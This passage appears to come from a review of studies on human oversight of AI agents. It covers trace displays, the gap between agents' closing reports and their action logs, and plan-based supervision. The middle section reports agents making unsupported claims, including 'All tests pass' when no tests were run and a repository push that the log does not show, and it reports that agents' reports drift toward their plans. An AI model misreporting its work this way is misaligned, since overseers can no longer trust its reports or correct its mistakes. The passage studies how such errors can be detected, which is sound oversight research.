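| Zhang and colleagues | Give the right answer after seeing the agent's | 168 → 130 seconds (right answers only) | 75% → 82% |
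| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge whether the agent's answer is right | 233 → 221 seconds | 73% → 77% |

People were faster with every new display, but accuracy rose most when the answer was in the trace. When people had to judge whether the agent's result was right, the accuracy gains were small enough to be due to chance. This pattern is only suggestive because the studies used different tasks and participants. A plausible explanation is that a better layout helps people find a known item faster, but reviewers looking for an unknown mistake still have to think of what might be wrong.

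### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many users never open the full log and read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with automatic records of what the agents did in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical closing message made four claims. On average, a closing message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

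Much of this is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The researchers also had a language model reconstruct the types of action from the report alone. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Even four correct items would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, so the low average mostly reflects how short the reports are. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in other sessions, so a reader can't use the level of detail to tell whether the work needs correcting.

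Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The study doesn't show how common this is, because the language model the researchers used to check claims against the logs agreed with a human on only 56% of a sample and was far more lenient towards the agent.

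Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They sorted actions into types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how much of the report's sequence appears in the same order in the plan and in the log:

drift = share of the report found in the plan − share found in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but actually reads, writes and writes again. Its report mentions writing and testing. Both items match the plan, but only writing matches the log. Drift is the share of reported items that match the plan minus the share that match the log, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions, drift was higher when agents departed further from their plans.

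However, part of that relationship comes from how drift is measured. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Drift can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of drift than it looks.

A display could address some of these problems by linking each claim to the recorded action behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging any claim about results, such as that tests passed, when the log contains no action that could have verified it. Developers interviewed by Yan and colleagues distrusted summaries written by agents and wanted to see recorded actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends screenshots or short video replays as evidence. Replays would need testing first, because the instant replay Smallman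 and St. John tried made people worse at noticing changes.

### What the agent never looked at

An overview linked to the log makes it quicker to check what the agent did, but it can't easily show what the agent should have done. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said of the agent's search, "I can't really check that. I can only check like certain facts". Zhang and colleagues' display has a similar limit because it selects pages that support the agent's answer and leaves out abandoned searches. It also missed about 14% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary. The hospital program that left out false sensor readings had the same weakness.

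Listing the agent's assumptions helps reviewers because each one suggests an alternative the agent did not pursue. Several participants wanted to change the assumptions and have the agent redo the work. But the list's completeness depends on who or what writes it. People wrote the lists by hand in these studies, and an automatically generated list might omit an important assumption.

Some mistakes are easier to prevent than to find afterwards. The 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Strategies based on a plan reduced agents' problematic actions more reliably than they improved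 people's ability to correct them.

For the aquarium task, the agent could have asked about the missing youth price, the family's home state and the days of the visits before calculating anything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants liked such questions, especially if the agent asked them all at once, but the researchers warn that asking about every small choice would be too burdensome.
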